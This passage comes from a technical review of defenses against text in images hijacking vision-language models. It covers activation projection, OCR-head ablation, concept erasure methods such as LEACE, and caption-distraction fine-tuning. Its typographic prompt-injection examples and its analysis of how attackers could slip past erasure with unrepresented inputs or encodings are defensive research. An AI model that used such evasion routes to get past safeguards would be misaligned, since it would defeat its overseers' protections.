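Steinberg and Gal conclude that the directions transfer to new kinds of text, which is true of InternVL on OCRBench, but the 4-point drop in Phi-4 is close to no transfer. The most effective layer also changes, from 18 to 30 to 4 in Qwen3-VL-4B. A defender has to choose the layers before knowing what text will arrive, so the drop in practice could be smaller than these maximums.

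The directions might have captured traces left by the inpainting instead of the text, so the researchers repeated the procedure with other ways of hiding the text. Reading fell by 69.6 points with LaMa, their usual inpainting model, 67.8 points with SDXL, another inpainting model, and 64.2 points with a simple blur. When they inpainted random boxes that contained no text, matched to the text boxes in number, area and shape, the first component carried only 12.3% of the variance and reading fell by 0.1 points. This is good evidence that the directions come from the text. The results also show that a simple blur works nearly as well as inpainting for finding them.

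### Side effects in the five models

To see what else the projection damaged, Steinberg and Gal chose three benchmarks whose questions do not require reading. CountBench asks how many objects an image contains, EmbSpatial asks where things are relative to each other, and RealWorldQA asks general questions about everyday photographs. The table shows the change in percentage points at the setting they highlight for each model.

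| Model | Layers, components removed | Reading | Counting | Spatial | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 17–19, five | −56.2 | +4.3 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17–19, five | not reported | +2.9 | −3.0 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12, five | −31.4 | +5.6 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Phi-4 | 8, three | −38.6 | +4.3 | −13.2 | −12.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2, one | −68.0 | −9.7 | −44.2 | −22.0 |

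The reading figures for Qwen3-VL-2B and Phi-4 come from columns labeled only "OCR" (optical character recognition, or reading text from images). They appear to be drops in accuracy rather than accuracies, because Phi-4's entry is just 6.2 at layer 28, where the projection has little effect.

Only Qwen3-VL-4B had good results, and even for that model, the setting that removed the most reading had larger side effects. Removing one component at each of layers 16–20 lowered reading by 86.1 points and RealWorldQA accuracy by 10. InternVL's utility retention on spatial questions was 36%, which would make it too unreliable for robots and other systems that need to know where things are.

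Four of the five models became better at counting. Steinberg and Gal suggest that text information competes with other visual information for room in the residual stream, so removing it leaves a cleaner signal for counting. Their explanation is plausible, but results for neighboring settings raise doubts about the size of the gain.

### Moving the projection by one layer

Steinberg and Gal tried 14 combinations of layers and components on Qwen3-VL-4B. They report the counting results as accuracies in the main text and as changes in an appendix. All results here are changes in percentage points from the unmodified model.

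| Layers | Components | Reading | Counting (main text) | Counting (appendix) | Spatial | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | −13.4 | +2.7 | +4.8 | −0.5 | −4.0 |
| 17 | 1 | −32.0 | −1.1 | −2.8 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 17 | 3 | −41.2 | +2.7 | −0.4 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| 17 | 5 | −53.6 | +4.8 | +5.3 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| 17 | 10 | −54.6 | – | −8.5 | – | – |
| 18 | 5 | −72.7 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 | −13.0 |
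| 19 | 5 | −27.3 | +4.8 | +0.2 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| 20 | 5 | −29.9 | 0.0 | +3.9 | −2.0 | −6.0 |
| 16–20 | 1 | −86.1 | −1.7 | −2.2 | −0.5 | −10.0 |
| 16–20 | 3 | −76.3 | +6.9 | +6.9 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 17–19 | 3 | −58.2 | +2.7 | +2.9 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| 17–19 | 5 | −56.2 | +4.3 | +4.3 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| 17–20 | 3 | −53.1 | +2.1 | −3.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 17–20 | 5 | −64.9 | – | −18.5 | – | – |

The two counting columns should agree but often don't. They differ by 4.6 points for layer 19 and by 5.6 points for layers 17–20 with three components, where one shows a gain and the other a loss. The main reported gain of 4.3 points is the same in both columns, but it is smaller than either of these differences. Steinberg and Gal also chose their preferred setting by its scores on these same benchmarks, so some of its advantage is probably luck.

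Small changes in settings have large effects. Adding layer 20 to layers 17–19, with five components removed at each, turned a counting gain of 4.3 points into a loss of 18.5. Removing more does not always reduce reading further. Removing one component at each of layers 16–20 lowered reading accuracy by 86.1 points, but removing three at each lowered it by 76.3. Projection at layer 18 alone lowered it by 72.7 points, but projection at layers 17, 18 and 19 together lowered it by 56.2.

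The fall in RealWorldQA accuracy at layer 18 disappears when the projection also covers layers 17 and 19, even though it still removes the same five components at layer 18. This is a problem for Steinberg and Gal's explanation, which attributes the fall to representations that reading and general visual reasoning share at that layer.

For a defender who wants to close the channel, the best setting is probably layers 16–20 with three components. It reduces reading by 20 points more than the setting Steinberg and Gal prefer, and lowers accuracy by only 1 point on spatial questions and 2 on RealWorldQA. The same setting did worse in Qwen3-VL-8B, where it lowered spatial accuracy by 6 points and RealWorldQA accuracy by 12. A defender would therefore have to repeat the search for each model and confirm the chosen setting on questions not used in the search.

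### Does the architecture explain the difference?

Steinberg and Gal attribute the side effects to how early a model merges vision with language. Phi-4 and InternVL pass all visual information to the language model at its input, and reading in these models is most sensitive to projection in the early layers (3–9 of 32 in Phi-4 and 2–3 of 36 in InternVL). The researchers argue that information about text is still mixed with other visual information at that depth, so projecting it out damages the rest. The Qwen3-VL models use DeepStack, which adds visual features at several layers. In the 4B version, reading is most sensitive to projection at layers 16–20 of 36, and the researchers argue that it has separated from other visual processing by then.

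The strongest evidence against this comes from InternVL. As a control, Steinberg and Gal also projected out five components at layers 19–22, well past the layers where they locate its reading. Counting accuracy went from 78.9% to 78.4%, spatial accuracy from 69.2% to 65.5% and RealWorldQA accuracy from 64% to 65%. They present this as confirmation that the later layers matter little, but the same row lists a 73.2-point drop in reading, larger than the 68.0-point drop from intervening at layer 2. If that figure is right, InternVL can lose most of its reading with about as little harm to its other abilities as Qwen3-VL-4B, and the damage at layer 2 came from intervening too early. The figure could be a misprint, since removing three components at layers 17–24 lowered reading by only 29.9 points. Rerunning this setting would resolve much of the question.

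DeepStack is also a weak explanation for a separation at layer 16, because Qwen3-VL adds its last visual features at layer 2. For the next 14 layers, its language model works much like one that received everything at the input. The color edits by Du and colleagues also suggest that the deeper entry points contribute little to Qwen3-VL's answers. Qwen3-VL-8B has the same design, number of layers and most sensitive layer as the 4B version, but it lost 14 points on RealWorldQA. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the removed directions may be more involved in reasoning in the wider model. That could be true, but then the architecture alone does not predict how much performance a model loses.

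### Heads that read

Projection removes directions regardless of which part of the model wrote them. In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked instead for the attention heads that read the text, which they call OCR heads. They rendered long passages of text as images, hid a short answer in them and asked the model for it. A head scored a hit each time the model wrote a token of the answer while the head attended most strongly to an image patch showing that answer. A head counted as an OCR head if its hits covered more than 10% of the answer on average, and in at least a tenth of 1,200 test cases.

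Masking the top 20 OCR heads in Qwen2-VL-7B lowered its score on questions about scanned documents from 76.3 to 59.7, while masking 20 random heads lowered it only to 75.1. On Natural Questions, where the model answers from typed passages, masking the OCR heads lowered the score only from 58.0 to 56.8. Baek and colleagues also masked 20 retrieval heads, which copy words from typed text. This had a larger effect on typed passages, where the score fell to 36.4, than on documents, where it fell to 67.1. These results suggest that a defender could remove much of a model's ability to read text in images with little effect on how it handles typed text.

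Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, found much less separation. They had models transcribe whole texts, tables and formulas instead of finding one answer. In Qwen2-VL-2B, 13 to 17 of the top 20 heads for transcription were also among the top 20 for copying from typed text. Disabling the transcription heads lowered recall on a text-only search task from 91% to between 25% and 40%. In the newer Qwen3-VL-2B, the effect depended on the kind of material used to choose the heads. Disabling 27 heads chosen for running text lowered recall only from 100% to 97%, but disabling those chosen for tables lowered it to 41%, and disabling those chosen for formulas lowered it to 34%.

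The two papers used different tasks and models of different sizes, so both results can be right. Together, the results point to a test missing from Steinberg and Gal's work. Their projection alters the tokens of the user's typed question as well as those of the image, but all three of their side-effect benchmarks consist of questions about images. None of them measures whether the model can still quote accurately from a typed document.

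Steinberg and Gal also tried ablating attention heads. They ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-4B by how much more they attended to text than to the background, and disabled the top 93. Reading fell by only 8.2 points, and counting rose by 5.0. Disabling 93 random heads lowered reading by 2.1 points and counting by 6.8, averaged over ten draws. This contrast in counting is some of the better support for the idea that reading interferes with counting.

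Choosing heads by their output rather than their attention removes far more of a model's ability to read. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by how strongly their output pushed the model toward the word printed in an image. When they replaced the output of the top 10% with its average, the models they tested, including two sizes of Qwen3-VL, could no longer transcribe the word. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads from the late layers, where most of the reading heads are, did less damage. The task explains part of the gap between the two studies, because transcribing a single printed word is easier to measure than answering questions about street scenes. Still, a head can attend to text without passing the word on, so attention is a poor guide to the effect of ablation.

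Feucht and colleagues also found that these heads process more than text. When they redirected the heads' attention to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B produced the word "feathers". In an image with subtitles and a mouse, two of the heads in Qwen3-VL-2B attended to the subtitles when the model was asked to transcribe them and to the mouse when it was asked about the animal. The researchers also got the same model to describe an ant as "an iPod resting on a green plant stem" by editing activations within the subspace that such heads read. The model therefore seems to use some of the same machinery to turn both written words and objects into language. Removing that machinery would keep the written word "iPod" from reaching the answer, but could also stop the model from naming a real iPod.

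### What survives, and the attack nobody ran on these models

Removing the directions blocks only part of the model's text reading, even at the most sensitive layers. With five components removed at layer 17, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered 42.3% of the reading questions correctly. In the 4B model, one setting lowered accuracy by 86.1 points, so the unmodified model must have scored at least 86.1%. The setting with the small side effects lowered accuracy by 56.2 points, which left it at about 30% or higher. Some of the correct answers may be guesses from context, such as the name on a familiar storefront. Testing the unmodified models on the painted-over photographs would show how many, but Steinberg and Gal do not report that accuracy. Even a lower score would not prove that the information was gone, since a model can fail to use information that its activations still contain.

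The method is also limited to scattered text in ordinary scenes. Inpainting models struggle to remove text from a dense document without damaging the layout, so the differences between the original and inpainted images would reflect both the missing text and the damaged layout. Steinberg and Gal warn that removing reading directions could have quite different effects on documents, where the text's meaning depends on its position on the page.

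The paper presents this work partly as a step toward defenses against prompt injection through images. But its reading tests ask the model to report the text, while in a typographic attack the question is about something else and the text is a distraction. A label that the model fails to spell out might still influence what it calls the object.

Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, studied this kind of influence directly by printing "Rate this image as 8/10", or another even number from 0 to 10, on street photographs and asking six models to score how visually appealing each scene was. When asked for a score without reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B returned the printed number every time for 2, 4, 6 and 8. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a linear probe identified the printed number with 98.5% accuracy at layer 7 and 100% at layer 14. Both layers come before the band where Steinberg and Gal's projection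 works best, so by that point the number's influence may already have spread to other tokens in a form that the reading directions do not cover. Shalankin did not try to remove the influence, so this is a guess, but his photographs would be a good way to test the projection.

Later researchers did attack models after suppressing text inside them, though not with this method. When Liu and colleagues disabled image-encoder heads, average accuracy on questions with misleading text rose from 63.0% to 63.9% in Qwen3-VL-4B and from 65.0% to 66.1% in the larger Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. The method closest to Steinberg and Gal's projection is in *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which also compares images with and without added text, estimates the directions that the text causes, and subtracts them to defend against typographic attacks. But it does this in image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list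 of labels and never need to read, so it can't show whether a model that answers questions in words would keep its other abilities.

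## What erasing a concept from activations guarantees

Steinberg and Gal could only measure how much reading ability remained after their projection, and in Qwen3-VL-4B a good deal did. Researchers who study text representations have proved that, after certain projections, no linear predictor can recover a chosen concept from the activations better than a constant guess. The proof is sound, but a later layer or an attacker can still exploit what it doesn't cover.

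The standard case is erasing gender from representations of short biographies. Bias in Bios, a dataset that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected from the web in 2019, labels each biography with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. A language model turns each biography into a vector, and a classifier predicts the profession from that vector. Gender is the unwanted channel, so an eraser should make it impossible to predict from the vector while keeping the profession predictable.

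### Projecting again and again

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear probe to predict gender, which yields a direction that separates women from men, and project that direction out of every vector. That probe can no longer predict gender, but a new one usually can, using another direction. So they train a new probe on the projected vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the more common gender.

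The first test used vectors for single words associated with men or women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. Learning the directions from data worked better than choosing them by hand. Removing ten learned directions lowered linear accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, such as "she" minus "he", lowered it only to 80.7%.

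The biographies experiment used 300 probes on vectors from BERT, an early language model whose vectors have 768 entries. The classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The bias measure compares the shares of women and men in each profession whom the classifier identified correctly. If it recognizes 85% of male surgeons and 70% of female surgeons, for example, the gap is 0.15. The root mean square of these gaps over all professions fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

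The same experiments allow a rough comparison with an input filter. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns from the biographies before classifying them. With a classifier based on word vectors, the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women was 0.71. Ravfogel and colleagues left the names and pronouns in, and projection lowered the correlation from 0.896 to 0.425 for the same type of representation. Projection therefore did better than filtering here, whereas blurring printed words in photographs worked better than disabling heads. A text detector can find nearly all of a printed word, but a biography without names and pronouns can still reveal gender through other details, such as a women's college. The 0.71 and 0.425 figures come from separate studies with slightly different data, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

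This kind of projection can damage more than intended because each round removes a direction that may also carry other information. *LEACE*, the 2023 paper discussed next, reports that after 20 rounds removed 360 directions from BERT to erase part-of-speech tags, a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing the most common one. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection along the difference between two groups' mean vectors protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds. It also disturbed the remaining word vectors less, although the 35 rounds did better on one test of gender associations.

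### Why equal means are enough

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why one projection can suffice. It proves that all classes of a concept have the same mean vector if and only if no linear predictor of that concept can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. This holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

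To see why equal means are sufficient, consider a linear predictor that gives a vector x the score b + w·x. If the loss is convex, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. That average score is b + w·μ₁ for women and b + w·μ₀ for men, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the groups' mean vectors. If both means equal the overall mean μ, both average scores equal b + w·μ. A constant predictor that gives everyone this score therefore has an average loss no higher than the original predictor's.

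Equal means are also necessary. Let y be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let p be the share of women. The best constant guess assigns everyone a probability p of being a woman. Starting from that guess, the slope of the average cross-entropy with respect to the weights is

E[(p − y)x] = p(μ − μ₁)

If no choice of weights improves on the constant guess, this slope must be zero, so μ₁ = μ and the men's mean also equals μ. Equivalently, every entry of the vector has zero covariance with the class label.

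The theorem also explains why iterative projection takes so many rounds. A probe's direction generally differs from the direction between the two means, so removing it leaves a difference between the means that the next probe can detect.

### The smallest change

Many transformations equalize the means, including one that replaces every vector with zeros. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least:

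r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

W is a whitening transformation, which rescales the data so that it has equal variance in every direction and no correlations between entries. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened data covaries with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE therefore finds the part of a vector that is linearly related to the concept, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it. With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

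r(x) = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where δ = μ₁ − μ₀. LEACE moves each vector along the difference between the means, by an amount that takes account of correlations among the entries.

An example from the paper shows the benefit. The first entry of each vector is unrelated to the concept, and the second is the sum of the first entry and the concept label, which is +1 or −1.

| Label | Original | Orthogonal projection | LEACE |
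|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so δ = (0, 2). An orthogonal projection, as in the earlier worked example, sets the second entry to zero and changes the vectors by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces the second entry with the first, which partly predicts it, and changes the vectors by a mean squared distance of 1. Both methods remove all information about the label.

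LEACE makes the smallest edit in the sense that it minimizes the average squared distance between original and edited vectors, among all transformations of the form Px + b that equalize the means. This holds whichever inner product defines the distance. LEACE may still not do the least harm to a particular task, since a small change in a direction the task depends on can matter more than a large change elsewhere.

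### LEACE on biographies and in language models

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove one direction from BERT's vectors for the biographies, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to chance. A profession classifier scored 77.3% on the edited vectors, down from 79.3% on the originals, and the root mean square gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Refitting therefore undid about two thirds of the reduction in bias, even though the vectors still met the theorem's condition.

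They also erased part of speech from every layer of seven language models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Editing one layer changes the activations in all later layers, so fitting every eraser on the unmodified model could leave some of the concept behind. They therefore fitted LEACE one layer at a time, passing the edited activations from each layer to the next before fitting it there. The table shows how many bits the models needed to encode each byte of text, where lower is better.

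| Model | Unmodified | Random directions erased | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
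| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL is an earlier method that equalizes the means with an orthogonal projection. The last column is a baseline that ignores context. After LEACE, three of the Pythia models predicted text worse than that baseline. Some loss is unavoidable, because predicting text requires information about whether a noun or a verb should come next. But SAL did much more damage than LEACE while giving the same linear guarantee, so a defender can infer little about the damage from the guarantee alone. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts, which would be closer to what a defender wants to remove.

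LEACE performs better on average, but it can lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. At certain layers in some models, the activations grew until the output was no longer a number. The fix was to mix in enough of the orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from rising, which still leaves the means equal.

### Equal means with different spreads

Suppose one class has the values −1 and +1 and the other has −3 and +3, all equally common. Both means are zero, so the best logistic probe has a weight of zero and gives every value a probability of 50%. LEACE would leave these values unchanged because they already satisfy its condition. Yet the absolute value is 1 throughout the first class and 3 throughout the second, so a classifier that uses it can separate the classes perfectly.

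A neural network can easily compute |x|. One unit outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, a second does the same for −x, and their sum is |x|. Feed-forward layers contain thousands of units of roughly this kind. The small network that recovered gender from word vectors 85.0% of the time had only one hidden layer.

A linear rule can do better than the theorem seems to allow, because the theorem concerns loss, not accuracy. A cutoff at 2 classifies three quarters of the values above correctly. For a more extreme case, suppose 90% of women have the value −1 and 10% have +9, while 90% of men have +1 and 10% have −9. The means are equal, but a cutoff at zero is right 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. The AUROC in the example above is 81%,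 compared with 50% for chance. Defenders testing an eraser should therefore report more than a linear probe's loss.

### When a probe learns the profession

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argued that a probe for one concept often relies on features of another concept. They proved that this can happen even when the first concept's own features predict it perfectly.

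For example, four people might each be represented by a profession entry and a gender entry: a female nurse at (1, 1), a male nurse at (1, −3), a female surgeon at (−1, 3) and a male surgeon at (−1, −1). The gender entry alone separates women from men, and the people nearest that boundary are at a distance of 1. A tilted boundary that weights both entries equally is at a distance of 1.41 from everyone, so training that maximizes the smallest distance produces the tilted one. Projecting out its direction moves the female nurse to (0, 0) and the male nurse to (2, −2). The two nurses had the same profession entry before the projection, but afterward the entry is 0 for the woman and 2 for the man, so it now depends on gender.

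Kumar and colleagues tested erasure on classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so a perfect eraser would have changed nothing. In one task, the classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to erase was the presence of negation words. When the concept and the task were correlated, iterative projection eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. On two Twitter tasks, it reduced accuracy to below 60%. Stopping the projection early did not prevent harm to the classifier. In an artificial dataset where the task and concept labels agreed 80% of the time, the classifier had become more sensitive to the concept by the time its accuracy started to fall. Changing the concept in the text then shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

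LEACE avoids one cause of this damage because it does not train a probe. Applied to the four people above, it moves both nurses to (1, −1) and both surgeons to (−1, 1). This removes gender but leaves the profession entry intact, because that entry has the same average for women and men. If most of the nurses in the sample were women, the difference between the women's and men's means would include features of nursing, and any linear eraser that met the theorem's condition would have to remove that difference. The same problem arises in speech, where features of a speaker's style can be entangled with the content.

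*Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a method that limits this loss. It equalizes the vectors' means across the unwanted concept while preserving their covariance with the task label. This is possible as long as that covariance does not lie entirely in the directions that must be removed.

### A later classifier with more than two classes

A linear eraser can also fail when the next step is a simple classifier. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, proved that, under certain assumptions, the predictions of a two-class classifier cannot reveal a concept that linear predictors cannot recover from its input, but the predictions of a classifier with more classes can reveal it.

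Suppose that women's vectors lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups have a mean of zero. A four-class classifier can use the weights (5, 5), (−5, 5), (−5, −5) and (5, −5), one pair for each quadrant. At the point (1, 1), the scores are 10, 0, −10 and 0, so the first class gets a probability above 99.9%. The predicted class identifies the quadrant, which determines the gender.

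Using the Bias in Bios dataset, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell trained classifiers to leak as much gender information as possible from vectors that a linear method had cleaned. Classifiers with four to eight classes leaked almost all of it. Those classes were chosen to reveal gender, and ordinary classifiers that distinguished pairs of professions leaked far less. The result shows that a leak is possible, but not how often normal training produces one.

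The refitted classifier in the LEACE experiment suggests that ordinary training can bring back some of the bias. One likely reason is that LEACE equalized the means over the whole dataset, while the gap compares women and men within each profession. If a feature is +1 for female nurses and male surgeons and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, its overall mean can be the same for women and men even though it identifies gender among nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues had already addressed this in 2020 by training each probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. Their gap after projection was 0.095, compared with 0.158 for the refitted classifier with LEACE, but their profession accuracy was also about three points lower.

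### What perfect erasure must cost

The obvious response is to demand that no predictor of any kind can recover the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on how much information can survive this:

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

X is the original representation, Z is the erased one, and A is the concept. The left side is the information Z retains about X, and the right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. For example, if there are four equally likely representations, two for women and two for men, X contains 2 bits. Knowing the gender leaves two possibilities, or 1 bit, so a perfectly erased version can keep at most 1 bit. An eraser reaches this limit by pairing each woman's representation with a different man's and giving both the same output.

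This bound concerns the representation as a whole, but a similar argument applies to a task correlated with the concept. Suppose there are equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and 90% of the nurses and 10% of the surgeons are women. A classifier that uses perfectly erased vectors must predict "nurse" at the same rate for women and men. If that rate is 50%, it misclassifies at least 40% of the women, because 90% of them are nurses, and at least 40% of the men, because only 10% of them are. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 60%, and no other rate does better. Linear erasure can reduce accuracy much less, partly because it equalizes only the average scores of the two groups.

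The paper's experiments on artificial data show the same trade-off. LEACE and iterative projection kept much of the original information but leaked the concept. Two earlier nonlinear methods hid the concept but lost much of the other information. The paper's own method reached the theoretical bound when the two groups' distributions had the same shape, but it requires those distributions as input, and for real embeddings they have to be estimated from samples.

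### Erasing against nonlinear predictors

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (July 2025) still called nonlinear erasure "largely an open problem". Two methods from 2026 have made considerable progress on it.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained a series of encoders to reduce a measure of statistical dependence between the vectors and the concept. With suitable settings, this measure is zero only if the two are independent, so it detects relationships that a comparison of means misses. They then tried to predict the concept from the encoded vectors with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the result of the most successful one. On three datasets, the best earlier methods left the concept 8 to 14 points more predictable than chance, while Obliviator brought it close to chance.

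*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) presents a method that preserves more of the useful information. An encoder compresses a vector x into a code z, and a decoder reconstructs x from z and the person's gender. Because the decoder receives the gender separately, z does not need to contain it. Training uses no profession labels and penalizes both reconstruction errors and any dependence between z and gender. The table compares the two methods' accuracies, in percent, on Bias in Bios at about the same gender accuracy. The ranges for Obliviator cover versions trained with and without profession labels.

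| Source of the vectors | Gender | Profession, Simai and colleagues | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56–61 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

Guessing gender gives about 56% accuracy, so Llama's high profession accuracy came with less complete erasure of gender. For BERT, profession accuracy was only about four points lower than with the classifier refitted after LEACE, and even nonlinear classifiers could barely predict gender better than guessing.

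Simai and colleagues also prove that their method erases the concept completely if reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of gender. The proof assumes that the rest of the vector is independent of gender to begin with, which is unlikely for biographies. Training also may not reach the ideal conditions, so the practical evidence for erasure is still that the classifiers they tried did not detect gender.

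Using these methods inside a running model is harder than using them to prepare vectors for a new classifier. *MANCE* (2026) notes that Obliviator's output can have a different number of entries from its input, in which case the model's next layer could not accept it. The code z is not in the model's original format either, but the decoder can turn z back into an ordinary vector if the decoder receives the same gender value for everyone. The MANCE method can be added to other erasers and keeps the edited activations close to those that natural inputs produce, which reduces side effects.

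### From average inputs to chosen ones

The LEACE theorem is about means over a distribution of inputs. Ravfogel and colleagues state the corresponding assumption for iterative projection, that the training data is large enough and comes from the same distribution as the data in use. An unrepresentative sample can cause problems even without an attacker. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing race from tweets reduced accuracy on sentiment more as the sample became more skewed.

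An attacker chooses inputs that the fitting data did not represent. In the four-point example, LEACE still replaces the second entry with the first for every possible vector, so an attacker who produces (1, 50) gets (1, 1). This removes the difference between the entries for any input, and no later layer, however nonlinear, can recover it from this vector. But the guarantee that this difference was the only place to find the concept applies only to the original data. If a new kind of input expresses the concept through the first entry, as in (5, 0), LEACE turns it into (5, 5), which preserves the signal and copies it into the second entry.

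An attacker could also exploit directions that the fitting data never used, because LEACE leaves any component with zero variance in that data unchanged. If a defender fitted the eraser on plain English, for example, text in an unusual encoding might activate directions that the eraser does not change. The attacker also needs only one input that works. In the example with equal means and different spreads, an input with the value +3 keeps that value after LEACE, and the attacker could still use it even though −3 balances it elsewhere in the data.

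Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can protect against every nonlinear predictor without damaging the representation, unless the defender knows in detail how the data is generated. They note that, in the worst case, a vector could contain the concept in encrypted form. An attacker on a deployed model has less freedom, because the model's later layers have to decode the concept for it to affect the output. But those layers are still far more powerful than the linear predictors in the theorem.

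A defender can add known attacks to the fitting data and recompute the projection. This takes little computation with LEACE, which needs only means and covariances and can update them as new examples arrive. The new projection equalizes the means for the enlarged sample, but an attacker who can query the defended model can then search for inputs outside that sample.

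## Steering a model toward one input and away from another

Erasing a channel is the wrong remedy when a model sometimes needs it. A photograph's caption may be irrelevant to one question and contain the answer to the next, so the model should rely on it less only when it doesn't help. Steering did not do this reliably in two tests, although its adjustable strength seems suited to the task. In one test on distracting captions, removing learned directions from the activations worked no better than removing random ones. In another, steering a model toward text reduced its preference for images in some cases but worsened an existing preference for text in others.

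### Counting the answers a caption spoils

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MoGround*, built a set of multiple-choice questions whose answers are in either an image or its caption, but not in both. For example, one question asks the color of a flag that appears in a painting but not in its caption, which describes scenes from Greek mythology. To check each question, they gave it to a strong model with the image alone, with the caption alone and with both. They kept a question about the image only if the model was right with the image alone and with both, but wrong with the caption alone. Two annotators checked 250 of the remaining questions and confirmed that about 97% could be answered from only one of the two sources.

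A model's distraction rate is the share of questions it answers correctly from the image alone but incorrectly when the caption is added. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 941 questions correctly from the image alone and got 128 of those (13.6%) wrong with the caption. This was the highest rate among seven open models, and InternVL3-8B had the lowest, at 3.4%. Captions also corrected 107 of LLaVA's wrong answers, so its overall accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

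Some of the effect comes from adding any text at all. On average, the true caption spoiled 7.8% of answers, the same words in random order spoiled 5.6%, and meaningless filler of the same length spoiled 3.6%. Captions that a person wrote to make a wrong option tempting spoiled far more, 27.4% on average. They spoiled 9.1% of answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11.7% from Claude Sonnet 5.

Models that were better at answering from the relevant input alone were harder to distract. Zhou and colleagues fitted a line to 70 combinations of model, subject and type of input:

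distraction rate ≈ 27 − 0.26 × accuracy from the relevant input alone

An accuracy of 88% corresponds to a distraction rate of about 4%, and an accuracy of 46% to about 15%. Reducing image resolution lowered a model's accuracy and raised its distraction rate along nearly the same line. Better vision may therefore reduce distraction without any special defense.

### The robustness vector

The defense that worked best is called a robustness vector, but it changes the model's weights, not its activations. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned each model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains two small matrices for each weight matrix it adapts. Multiplying the two gives an update Δ, and the defender adds a fraction w of it to the original weights W:

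W' = W + wΔ

At w = 0.5, for example, a weight of 0.30 with an update of 0.08 becomes 0.34.

For image questions, the training omitted the caption half the time, used the true caption a quarter of the time, and used a false caption that pointed to a wrong option the remaining quarter. For text questions, it always kept both inputs and penalized departures from the original model's answers. This encouraged the model to rely less on captions without losing the ability to use them.

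The researchers tried values of w from 0 to 1.5. Distraction was lowest between 0.5 and 0.75. Above that range, distraction rose again and general ability kept falling, by as much as 10.3 points in one model at w = 1.5. They chose 0.5 and compared it with three methods that don't change the model's weights, including an instruction to judge from the image when it conflicts with the caption and an instruction to reason step by step.

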